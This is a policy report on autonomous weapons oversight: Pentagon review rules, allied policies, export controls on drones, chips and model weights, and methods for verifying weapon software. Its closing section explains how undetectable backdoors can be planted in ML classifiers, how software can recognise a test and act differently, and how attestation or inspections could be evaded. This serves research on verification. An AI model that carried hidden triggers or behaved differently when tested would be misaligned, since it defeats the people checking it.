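The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, as reproduced in AGORA, requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees of a waiver within 30 days. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reasons for the waiver and say how long it should last. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex, which would probably contain the most useful details.

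### Legal reviews and software updates

Lawyers also review new weapons, as Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires of its parties. The United States has not joined the protocol but conducts similar reviews under its own policy.

Lawyers reviewing a weapon first ask whether any treaty bans it. They then consider whether it would cause unnecessary suffering and whether soldiers can direct it at a specific military target. For an autonomous weapon, the answer to the last question depends partly on where soldiers use it. Careful reviewers would therefore approve a particular version of the software for particular conditions.

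A software update can make the evidence from a weapon review obsolete without visibly changing the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I does not specify how much a weapon must change before it counts as new. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is more precise about its own senior review, requiring a new one if an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the weapon falls outside the earlier approval.

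Whether an update needs another review depends largely on how broadly officials worded the original approval. If they approved a drone to attack tanks in open country by day, an update for night attacks would probably need another review, but the same update might not if they had approved the drone to attack "armoured vehicles". A service that expects frequent changes therefore has a reason to ask for broad wording at the start.

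An army that retrains its model every night produces 365 versions a year, far more than lawyers could review one by one. Lawyers could instead approve a range of changes in advance, such as any retraining that adds no target types and does not increase error rates on a standard test, and review only the versions that fall outside that range.

Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews or show them to anyone. Only a minority of the protocol's more than 170 parties have disclosed that they conduct such reviews regularly.

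### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the military's adoption of AI. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon had not released a new version by late September, according to IANS. It appears not to have published one by early December either, which would leave the 2023 text in force.

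The memorandum directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also to ensure that AI systems are reliable and controllable. Either aim could shape the revision. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of compressing tests or reducing commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Among other questions, he asked how the new text would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops.

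Analysts disagree about how much the directive's definitions should change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. That could bring targeting databases under the directive, but officials would then have to decide which of the databases' many updates needed approval. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours updating the existing definitions.

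In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would make the directive's review process law. The draft largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026). It would also require weapons to keep records of how they selected targets and create a database of failures and near misses. A president can rewrite the directive now, but changing the review process once it is law would require another vote in Congress.

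The organisations that buy the weapons may also change. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, with a target date of 1 October 2027. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is meant to move decisions and money closer to front-line units. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a memo saying that if Congress does not grant the command the powers it wants, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

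Neither announcement changes who approves autonomous weapons. The current directive applies to every part of the Pentagon, so it would cover the new command. But the duty to submit weapons for review falls on the military departments, the special operations command and the defence agencies. If the new command buys its own drones, the revised directive should state who submits them for review.

### British and French policies

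Britain's main policy is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers all the ministry's AI, from office software to weapons. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. Separate British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets.

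The British and American documents cover different systems. The British policy applies to a targeting database that uses AI even if a person approves every strike, while the American directive may not. A munition that only compares radar signals with a stored library would be autonomous under the directive, but it might contain no AI and so fall outside the British policy. Both governments could therefore truthfully report following their own rules while reviewing different kinds of systems.

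France has gone further and said it will not develop fully autonomous lethal weapons. In 2021, its Defence Ethics Committee described these as weapons that could change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework and act without any assessment by commanders. The committee accepted lethal weapons that make some decisions autonomously under human command. The Harpy would probably be permitted, because people write its library and the weapon cannot add to it. So France's promise is easier to keep than it sounds, and it would not rule out many of the weapons that the Geneva definition covers.

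### Declarations and summits

The United States has tried to spread its approach through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the State Department issued in November 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service, 58 states had endorsed it a year later. They included Britain, France and Japan, but not Russia or China.

The declaration's measures resemble those in the directive. Under it, states should conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, train personnel, test systems throughout their life cycles and be able to deactivate any that behave in unintended ways. The declaration is not binding, and it gives no state the right to see another's reviews.

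Support for a similar text was weaker at the military AI summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Of the 85 participating states, 35 endorsed 20 principles, and the United States and China declined. About 60 states, including the United States, had endorsed the document from the previous summit in Seoul in 2024. The 2026 principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, testing and training. Signatories also agreed to share information about their national oversight where security allowed. This commitment would help outsiders most, but each government decides what its security allows.

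### Anthropic's terms of use

A supplier can also restrict military software through its contract. In July 2025, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It later asked the companies to allow use for "all lawful purposes", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Anthropic was reportedly willing to relax other terms but refused to let its Claude models be used for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons.

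Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not object to autonomous weapons in principle and said they might prove critical to national defence. But he argued that frontier AI systems, the most advanced general-purpose models, "are simply not reliable enough" to power them today. The company that trains a model is well placed to know its weaknesses.

Pentagon officials worried that Anthropic might disapprove of some operations and try to limit them. The Pentagon told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that responsibility for using AI lawfully rests with the operator and the chain of command. Commanders, unlike companies, answer to elected leaders. An army also has good reason to avoid depending on software that a supplier could withdraw during a war.

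On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it, allowing up to six months to phase out its products. Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts. A district judge granted it a preliminary injunction on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court refused its request for a stay.

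The dispute was about a possible future use. The Pentagon is not publicly known to have put Claude or any other frontier model in an autonomous weapon. If officials apply the directive properly, its tests should exclude models that are too unreliable. Anthropic's restriction would matter most if officials waived the review, lowered the standard or made a mistake.

In June, the White House memorandum told agencies to ensure that no company could disable a military AI system or block its use. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, though they can grant exceptions lasting up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz note that many people see the termination rule as a response to the dispute.

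Contracts would be a weak form of arms control even without that order. A restriction binds only one supplier's customers, so a government can avoid it by buying another company's model, using one with freely available weights or training its own. The supplier also may not know whether the customer complies. Anthropic reportedly had to ask the Pentagon how it was using Claude, which suggests it could not find out for itself.

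### What other governments can learn

A foreign government can read the Pentagon's directive to learn how it defines autonomous weapons, who approves them and what questions those officials ask, but not how the officials answered. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 congressional report that identified no weapon as having gone through the senior review, and says a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual systems in January 2023. The Pentagon may have conducted no reviews by 2019, or it may have conducted several in secret.

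Official summaries are not always reliable either. The directive sets out how to approve weapons that select and engage targets without further human input, and the Congressional Research Service states that the directive's requirement for human judgement does not mean keeping a person in the loop. Yet in June 2026, the Pentagon told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when using autonomous capabilities.

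The Pentagon must report to Congress every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, and must tell Congress within 30 days if it changes the directive. In October 2026, a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The report is evidence that practice can differ from published rules, but this kind of oversight requires a legislature with the power to investigate its own military, which many states lack.

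Governments could reveal more without exposing their designs. They could, for example, publish how many autonomous weapons they approved, rejected, exempted and waived each year, with a broad description of each type. Other states could not confirm these totals but could sometimes disprove them. If a state reported no autonomous weapons of any kind and investigators then recovered a drone with a search mode and a library of target profiles, the state would have to explain the discrepancy. The figures would need to include exemptions and waivers, because otherwise the state could reply that the drone had never needed a review.

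## Export controls on drones, chips and software

The Pentagon's directive covers weapons that the American armed forces develop or buy, while export controls cover what companies sell abroad. Governments enforce these controls with licences, audits and prosecutions, so civilian officials already check some of the trade in drones, drone parts and software.

### From item to licence

Most export controls start from a list of items. Each entry usually sets a technical threshold, and a company may need a licence to export anything above it. The American entry for non-military drones, 9A012, is typical. As the Federal Register (2026) printed it in January, the entry covered drones that could fly out of the operator's natural sight and stay in the air for at least an hour. It also covered drones with an endurance of 30 minutes to an hour if they could take off and fly steadily in gusts of 46.3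 kilometres an hour.

An exporter whose drone fits the description looks up the reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology, and checks them against a chart of countries. The sale may need a licence, or it may qualify for an exception that only requires the exporter to notify the government and report on the sale. The exporter must also consider who will use the drone and why, because a sale to an army may need a licence even if the same sale to a farmer would not.

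The United States changed its export-control thresholds for drones twice in 2026. Suppose a company makes a surveying drone that flies for 45 minutes, can handle strong gusts and has a range of 20 kilometres.

| Date of export | Where the drone could go without a licence |
|---|---|
| Before 20 January 2026 | Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom |
| From 20 January | Most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinates export controls |
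| From 13 August | Most countries |

In August, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026) raised the threshold for national security controls from 30 minutes to three hours and dropped the gust test. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, had argued in January that buyers could already get similar drones from other countries. It expected the January changes to cut licence applications by only 30 a year.

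Exports to military buyers in certain countries still need a licence, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*. This is harder to enforce than the endurance limit, which can be checked by timing a flight, because a company on the American list of restricted buyers can order through a subsidiary with another name. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its restrictions to affiliates of some listed companies. It soon suspended that rule, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027.

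### Large drones and the missile rules

The best-known drone thresholds come from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which states set up in 1987 to limit the spread of missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction. The regime now has 35 partners. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* describes it as an informal, voluntary arrangement that each partner implements through its own laws.

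The strictest category of the Missile Technology Control Regime, Category I, covers rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The founders chose 500 kilograms because they thought a simple nuclear warhead would weigh roughly that much. Partner governments are supposed to apply a "strong presumption of denial" to requests to export Category I systems. Category II includes other drones that can fly 300 kilometres, whatever their payload, and governments consider those exports case by case. An official can estimate range and payload from the engine, fuel and airframe without seeing any software. The guidelines cover both armed and unarmed drones, so nobody has to prove that a reconnaissance drone could carry a bomb.

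The thresholds put slow surveillance drones in the same category as large cruise missiles. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*, the United States decided in 2020 to relax its treatment of selected Category I drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour, as the Predator, the Reaper and the Global Hawk do. New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* defended the change, arguing that many drones met the definition without posing the nuclear threat the regime was meant to prevent.

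In September 2025 the United States began to review requests for certain drones the way it reviews requests for fighter aircraft. China Daily (2025) reported that this cleared the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* quoted an American official as saying the policy would make the United States "the premier drone provider instead of ceding that space to ...". CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* described the change as modest and called for more radical reform.

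There is a reasonable case for both changes, because an ally that can buy F-16s gains little extra striking power from a Reaper. But they show how weak a voluntary threshold is, since one partner reinterpreted it twice in five years to help its own manufacturers. Autonomy did not affect the classification, so a Reaper that chose its own targets would be in the same category as one operated by a crew on the ground.

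The Wassenaar Arrangement lists military goods and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its dual-use entry for drones had the same 30-minute and one-hour thresholds that the United States used until August. Its military list covers drones of any size that were designed or modified for military use. Members copy these entries into national law. The UK government's *UK Export Control List 2025* (2025), for instance, marks entries from Wassenaar with a W and those from the missile regime with an M. The lists are slow to update because Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia is a member.

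The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 is binding, and more than 110 states have joined. It covers eight categories of conventional weapon, including combat aircraft, missiles and small arms. A party must refuse an export if it knows that the buyer would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes, and it must assess the risk of other serious violations of humanitarian law. Both tests depend on the buyer's likely conduct, which an official cannot measure. The treaty also does little to control commercial quadcopters, which fall outside its categories until someone arms them, and perhaps even then. China joined in 2020, but Russia has not joined, and the United States has signed but not ratified the treaty.

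Chinese rules matter more for small drones because Chinese companies make most of them. In September 2023 China began requiring licences for certain drones and parts, including some engines, thermal cameras, lasers and radio equipment. It also banned companies from exporting any other civilian drone they knew was for military use. A trader can get round this ban by describing the buyer as a farm supplier. Both Russia and Ukraine continued to build drones with Chinese motors, batteries and circuit boards.

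### Small drones below the thresholds

The missile regime's thresholds exclude nearly all the drones that Ukraine and Russia use in the greatest numbers. The figures in this table are approximate.

| Drone | Range | Payload | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 Reaper | Over 1,000 km | 1,700 kg | I |
| Shahed-136, an Iranian one-way attack drone | Over 1,000 km | 50 kg | II |
| Quadcopter with an explosive charge | 20 km | 2 kg | Neither |

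The quadcopter would need 250 times the payload and 15 times the range to reach Category I. Yet 250 of them could together deliver the same weight of explosive, each to a different target. The regime's founders wanted to stop one aircraft from destroying a city, so it made sense to ignore small payloads.

Endurance thresholds also do not cover autonomous drones that find their targets within minutes. After the August change, an American company needs no licence to sell drones with a flight time of nearly three hours to civilian buyers in most countries.

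Military lists cover part of this gap. The US Munitions List includes drones of any size that are "specially designed to incorporate a defense article". The law firm Steptoe adds that a manufacturer should check whether a stricter military entry applies if it gives a drone even one feature for a military customer that it would not also include for civilian purposes. Software that recognises tanks would probably be such a feature, but software that recognises lorries might not be, because a company that surveys traffic could use it too. None of these entries would cover an ordinary drone whose buyer adds the explosive and the software after delivery.

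### Cameras and processors

Governments can also control the parts that make a drone useful as a weapon. The August rule kept stricter controls on drones with certain thermal cameras, lasers and navigation sensors. The bureau explained that an adversary could otherwise buy a cheap drone and remove the expensive camera.

American export rules have long been more lenient towards many uncooled thermal cameras that produce no more than nine images a second. At that rate, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour travels about three metres between images, which makes a moving vehicle harder to hit but does little to protect a parked one. Many attacks need only an ordinary daylight camera of the kind found in phones.

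The rules for advanced processors use total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The main threshold is 4,800. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, scores about 15,800. A module small enough to fit in a drone and rated at 100 trillion eight-bit operations per second scores at most 800.

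In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding such a module, from Nvidia's Jetson Orin series, in the V2U, a Russian drone that the agency said could find and select targets by itself. American sanctions ban sales of these modules to Russia whatever their score, but buyers in most other countries can order them easily. Lowering the threshold from 4,800 to a few hundred would extend the controls to these modules, and also to many of the chips in games consoles, cars and factory robots.

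### AI chips in late 2026

The United States has mainly tried to restrict the much more powerful chips used to train and run large AI models. It has expanded these controls since October 2022, though not steadily. In January 2026, it moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for some chips going to China, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). According to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the H200 is eligible if the exporter meets conditions that include testing by a third party in the United States and checks on the customer.

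Companies could also avoid the controls by renting computing power. In 2009 the bureau had concluded that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore lawfully use the same chip in another country's data centre.

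A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that more than 20 countries are under embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. The threshold is a combined score of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H200 chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that share work over a network count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing the chips among several buildings.

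The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), there is "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies that have their headquarters or parent company in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, and says some of those chips may have ended up in China.

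These controls could slow the development of large models, including those that help military staff search intelligence and plan strikes. They would do much less to stop someone from training a drone's classifier. Training ResNet-50, a standard image classifier from 2015, on 1.3 million photographs takes roughly 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> arithmetic operations. One H200 running at 30% of its rated speed could do that in about three hours. A better model might need a hundred times as much computation, but the same chip would still finish in under two weeks. An army could also use older chips that it already owns or that current rules allow it to buy.

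### Swarming software and training tools

One entry on the US Munitions List comes close to regulating autonomy directly. It covers flight control and vehicle management systems for drones "with swarming capability". It defines these as drones that interact without human input to avoid collisions and fly in formation, and that can either adapt in real time to changes in their surroundings or, if armed, "coordinate targeting". The entry sets no minimum number of drones, which avoids the argument over how many make a swarm. A neighbouring entry covers flight control systems that, without pilot input, change an aircraft's path to reduce the danger from hostile threats, for example by dodging an interceptor.

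Neither entry covers a single drone that recognises a lorry and dives on it, although the list includes fire control computers. A company might also sell software that only keeps drones apart and in formation, as in a light show, and leave the buyer to add shared targeting.

Licensing officials can more easily get technical details about a product than treaty inspectors can. A company that wants a licence has to describe its product to its own government, which can refuse the application if the company withholds details. The company also has less reason to fear that those details will reach an enemy than it would if a foreign inspector asked for them.

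In January 2020 the United States tried to control a tool for making targeting software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a licence to export it anywhere except Canada. The control covered programs "specially designed" for training a deep convolutional neural network, a common type of image-recognition model, to analyse satellite and aerial images, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes New 0Y521 Control on Certain Machine Learning* (2020). The control was temporary, but the bureau was still renewing it two years later, in its *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022).

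The entry covered only programs that had every feature on a list, including a graphical interface for marking objects in the images. It did not cover a tool that did the same job from typed commands, or a general-purpose program for training image classifiers. Drafters had little choice, because a broader entry would have covered software that thousands of companies and universities use every day.

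### Model weights and published software

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. In January 2025 the Biden administration created the first American control on exporting weights, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The new entry, 4E091, applied to "closed" weights, which the developer keeps private (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). It covered only models that had taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, about 30 million times as many as ResNet-50 took.

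The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally removed the entry. Officials therefore never had to find out whether they could detect weights being sent abroad. A drone's classifier can be small enough to send as an email attachment, while a large model's weights may fill several hard drives.

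Even while the entry was in force, a developer could exempt a model from it by publishing the weights. American dual-use controls generally do not apply to software freely available to the public, apart from some encryption software. The exemption's supporters point out that licensing cannot retrieve a file that people have already copied, and that controlling published code would restrict research and free speech. But the exemption is large for drones, because a manufacturer can download an open-source program that detects vehicles and retrain it on its own pictures of tanks.

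The rules for military designs are stricter, but they are also hard to enforce online. In 2013 the State Department told the company Defense Distributed to take down its plans for a 3D-printed gun while officials considered whether posting them required a licence. People had already downloaded the plans about 100,000 times.

### Parts in the wreckage

Investigators have learned much about export controls by taking apart weapons recovered in Ukraine. The Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, examined 27 Russian weapons and other military systems for *Silicon Lifeline* (2022) and found at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component, most from American companies. Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons, studied Iranian-made drones the same year and found parts from more than 70 manufacturers in 13 countries and territories. 82% of the parts came from companies based in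 the United States.

Many of the parts in the 82% were ordinary chips that nobody needed a licence to export, and some manufacturers had sold them years before the invasion, so the figure does not measure how many parts evaded American controls. Only about 80 of the 450 kinds in the London study were under those controls. An American company may also have made a chip in one Asian country and sold it through a distributor in another, so the brand does not show that the chip came from the United States.

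The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia imported about $8.8 billion of "battlefield goods", the goods that Ukraine's allies consider most important to Russian weapons production, in the first ten months of 2023. That was only about 10% less than before the sanctions. The estimate depends on customs records, which miss some smuggling, but it suggests that Russia found new suppliers for most of what it had lost.

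Many of the goods went through traders in places such as Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. A trader who appears to be an ordinary customer can buy parts and resell them to Russia, and the original exporter may never know. Checking is slow because American officials normally need the host government's cooperation to visit a warehouse abroad.

Prosecutors have caught some of these networks. Kristina Puzyreva pleaded guilty in 2024 to laundering money for a group that shipped American electronics to Russia. According to the court filing in Rupprecht Law's *Drone Export Control Laws*, the group bought and shipped "millions of dollars in dual-use electronics", and investigators later found such components in drones and guided missiles in Ukraine. Even $10 million would be only about 0.1% of the imports in the Kyiv estimate, so prosecuting a group of this size can punish smugglers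 without much reducing the supply.

### Delay, cost and records

Imperfect controls can still delay production. A manufacturer that loses its supplier has to find another processor, redesign the circuit board and adapt the software. This may take months, and the replacement may be slower or heavier. The delay matters most during a war, when a few months' advantage can be decisive, and least to a state that has time to build up stocks.

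Controls also raise prices, which may affect small drones more than large ones. Suppose smuggling triples the price of a $250 processor module. The extra $500 doubles the cost of a $500 quadcopter but adds only 1% to the cost of a $50,000 long-range drone. An army buying a million autonomous quadcopters would pay an extra $500 million, unless it could buy a similar module from a country with no such control.

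The records that export controls generate may be their most useful contribution to arms control. American exporters must keep them for five years. Investigators who trace a processor to its manufacturer by serial number can ask who bought it, then follow the invoices from trader to trader until they learn how it reached an army. Software downloaded for free, however, may leave no invoice, licence or customs form.

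Export controls restrict buyers but do not stop states from arming themselves with weapons they make. The United States needs no export licence to equip its own forces with swarming drones, and the Missile Technology Control Regime does not limit how many Reaper drones it may own. China can make the airframes, cameras and processors for small drones at home, so other countries' refusal to sell them would do little to stop it from building an autonomous force. As more countries learn to make these parts, fewer will need imports that another government could block.

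## Checking software and human control

If a state builds drones from its own parts, other governments have no licences or invoices to study, so they need evidence from the weapon itself or from the people who make and use it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) rate how well states could check several kinds of AI agreement. They call the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort, but they expect the same effort to make rules on data centres verifiable. Weapons are harder to monitor because they move around and their owners have stronger reasons to keep the designs secret.

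### Reading the code

The most direct way to check a weapon's software is to show it to inspectors. They would need the source code, the installed program, the model's weights and the tools that turned the code into the program. Otherwise a state could show them the code for one program and install another.

Inspectors can read ordinary code to find the instruction that arms a quadcopter's charge and every part of the program that can trigger it. If every route to that instruction passes through a pilot's command, that is good evidence of human control. Inspectors cannot read a trained model's weights in this way.

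To show that a weapon has no autonomous mode, inspectors would have to examine all of its software, since any part they skipped could contain one. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, call this "virtually impossible" and expect states to find the attempt far too intrusive. The components of autonomy also have innocent uses. A piloted drone may draw boxes around vehicles on the pilot's screen and follow the vehicle the pilot marks. Very little extra code would let the drone choose the vehicle itself.

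*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a report for a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a way to reduce the amount of software inspectors must check. It divides a weapon into "verification zones", which inspectors may examine, and "quarantine zones", which they may not. Inspectors would assume that AI controls everything in a quarantine zone. On an armed drone, the system that releases missiles would be in a verification zone, behind a short program that accepts firing commands only from a human operator. Inspectors could read that program and ignore the navigation and fuel systems.

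This might work for a large drone that fires missiles, although Mittelsteadt expects that many weapons would need substantial redesign. Both this approach and Russell's proposal to separate the onboard computer from the firing circuits are less suited to a quadcopter that crashes into its target. Harack and colleagues also point out that a computer on the ground could send the firing command in place of a person, although the drone would then need a radio link.

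Mittelsteadt also suggested looking for specialised AI chips. If the firing system has no such chip and no connection to one, AI probably does not control it. He conceded that an ordinary processor might be enough to run AI on a small drone. Finding an AI chip would be only weak evidence that AI controls the firing system, because many processors made for phones and cameras now include circuits for AI.

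### Thirty thousand trials without a mistake

Inspectors who cannot understand a model from its weights can still watch what the weapon does. In an observed trial, they might place vehicles around a test range, have the crew launch a drone with a dummy charge, and record what it attacks.

One trial can prove that a weapon is able to do something, but proving that it rarely makes mistakes takes many more. If an inspector sends the stop command mid-flight and the drone turns back within two seconds, the command works in those conditions.

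Suppose the weapon attacks the wrong object with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of completing *n* trials without a mistake is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. After *n* clean trials, inspectors can rule out, with 95% confidence, any error rate that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

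Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A hundred error-free trials therefore show only that the error rate is below about 3%.

| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no mistakes | Trials needed with one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

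At 100 flights a day, 30,000 trials would take 300 days. The weapon would also have to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. If its true error rate were 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it would have only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a mistake. At 1 in 100,000, the chance would be 74%.

The result applies only to the software version and conditions that the inspectors tested. Thirty thousand summer flights over the same ten lorries would show little about how the model performs in snow. The flights would also not be independent trials, because a model that mistakes one of those lorries for a tank will probably do so every time. If terrain, weather and camouflage produced ten distinct sets of conditions, inspectors would need 300,000 trials to establish the same limit in each. They would have to repeat the trials whenever the army retrained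 its model, even if it did so every week.

Trials are least reliable when a weapon's owner wants to deceive the inspectors. A crew can select a cautious mode before they arrive, or the software can recognise the test range from its coordinates. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars had detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI governance, argues more broadly that behavioural tests cannot verify the safety claims that governance now requires.

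### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone can trigger with a slightly altered input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable to anyone with realistic computing power.

Their first method uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but a program can easily check. Whoever trains the model adds a component that examines tiny details of each input, such as slight differences in the brightness of pixels. If those details form a valid signature, the component changes the model's answer. Otherwise, the model behaves normally. A tester who can only submit images and see the answers would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor. The method works with any model, although an inspector who could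 look inside the model might notice the extra component.

The second method hides a backdoor even from an inspector who has the complete model and its training data. The trainer follows the normal procedure but secretly manipulates the "random" numbers it uses. The proof covers two fairly simple kinds of model and does not extend to the deep networks that usually recognise vehicles in images.

A weapon's classifier with such a backdoor could ignore people in every test. In wartime, the drone's camera software could add the trigger to each image, and the classifier would start treating people as targets. There is no public evidence that any army has done this. A state able to change the camera software could cheat more simply by replacing the whole model.

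*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor cannot be hidden this well if the trainer plants it only through the labels on training examples. An inspector with full access to the model, and as many labelled examples as the attacker used, could repeat the training and recover the rule that triggers the backdoor. Experiments on four language models agreed with the proof. But weapons inspectors would first have to obtain examples of the trigger. The result also doesn't cover backdoors that a government plants in its own model by manipulating the random numbers or editing the weights directly.

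Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the checker could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the trainer used them correctly. This would require inspectors to be involved before training began, so it would not help with models that armies already have.

### Recognising an approved version

Once inspectors have tested one version of the software, they need a way to recognise it again. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing even one character of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the file. Mittelsteadt proposed that inspectors record the hash of the approved software and compare it with a new hash taken at each visit, so they would not need to keep a copy of the code.

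Matching hashes show that two files are the same, but don't show how the software behaves. If the approved model mistakes tractors for tanks, every copy with the same hash will too. Inspectors also have to include the settings in the hash. If a quadcopter has a menu with piloted and autonomous modes, and the hash covers only the program, the hash will be the same in both modes.

A weapon's owner could store the approved hash on its computer and display it while running different software. Remote attestation is meant to prevent this. A protected chip hashes the software as it loads and combines the result with a new random number from the inspector, so that the owner cannot reuse an old response. The chip then signs the combined result with a key that never leaves it.

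Phones and cloud computers already use versions of this method, but their users generally trust the chip's manufacturer. A rival state might not trust the manufacturer, especially if the weapon's owner made the chip. The drone could also carry a second computer that the protected chip does not measure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a framework for AI audits whose highest level includes hardware attestation and destructive testing of samples, but the framework's designers call its highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

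Harack and colleagues describe a more elaborate scheme for weapons. Both sides would check a facility where the owner loads an approved model into the weapon. The weapon's chip would encrypt the model with its own secret key, and inspectors would record a hash of the encrypted version. They could later check the weapon, and perhaps its wreckage, without seeing the model. Harack and colleagues know of no existing hardware that can do this and estimate that developing it would take several years, if it is possible.

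Mittelsteadt's other idea was to monitor the faint radiation that electronics emit when they run code. A sensor could record the normal pattern and report any change. In an experiment he cites, researchers used this method to detect malware more than 99% of the time. However, ageing circuits and nearby radar jammers can also change the pattern. Harack and colleagues also doubt the method would be reliable against a state trying to deceive it.

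### After the inspector leaves

None of these checks prevents the owner from replacing compliant software as soon as the inspectors have gone. Mittelsteadt accepts that inspections "only offer certainty in the very short term".

Short notice helped inspectors under the CFE Treaty because a regiment could not hide its tanks in a few hours. But a regiment could reinstall approved software on thousands of drones in that time, so inspectors would need to arrive almost without warning or seal the drones' computers between visits.

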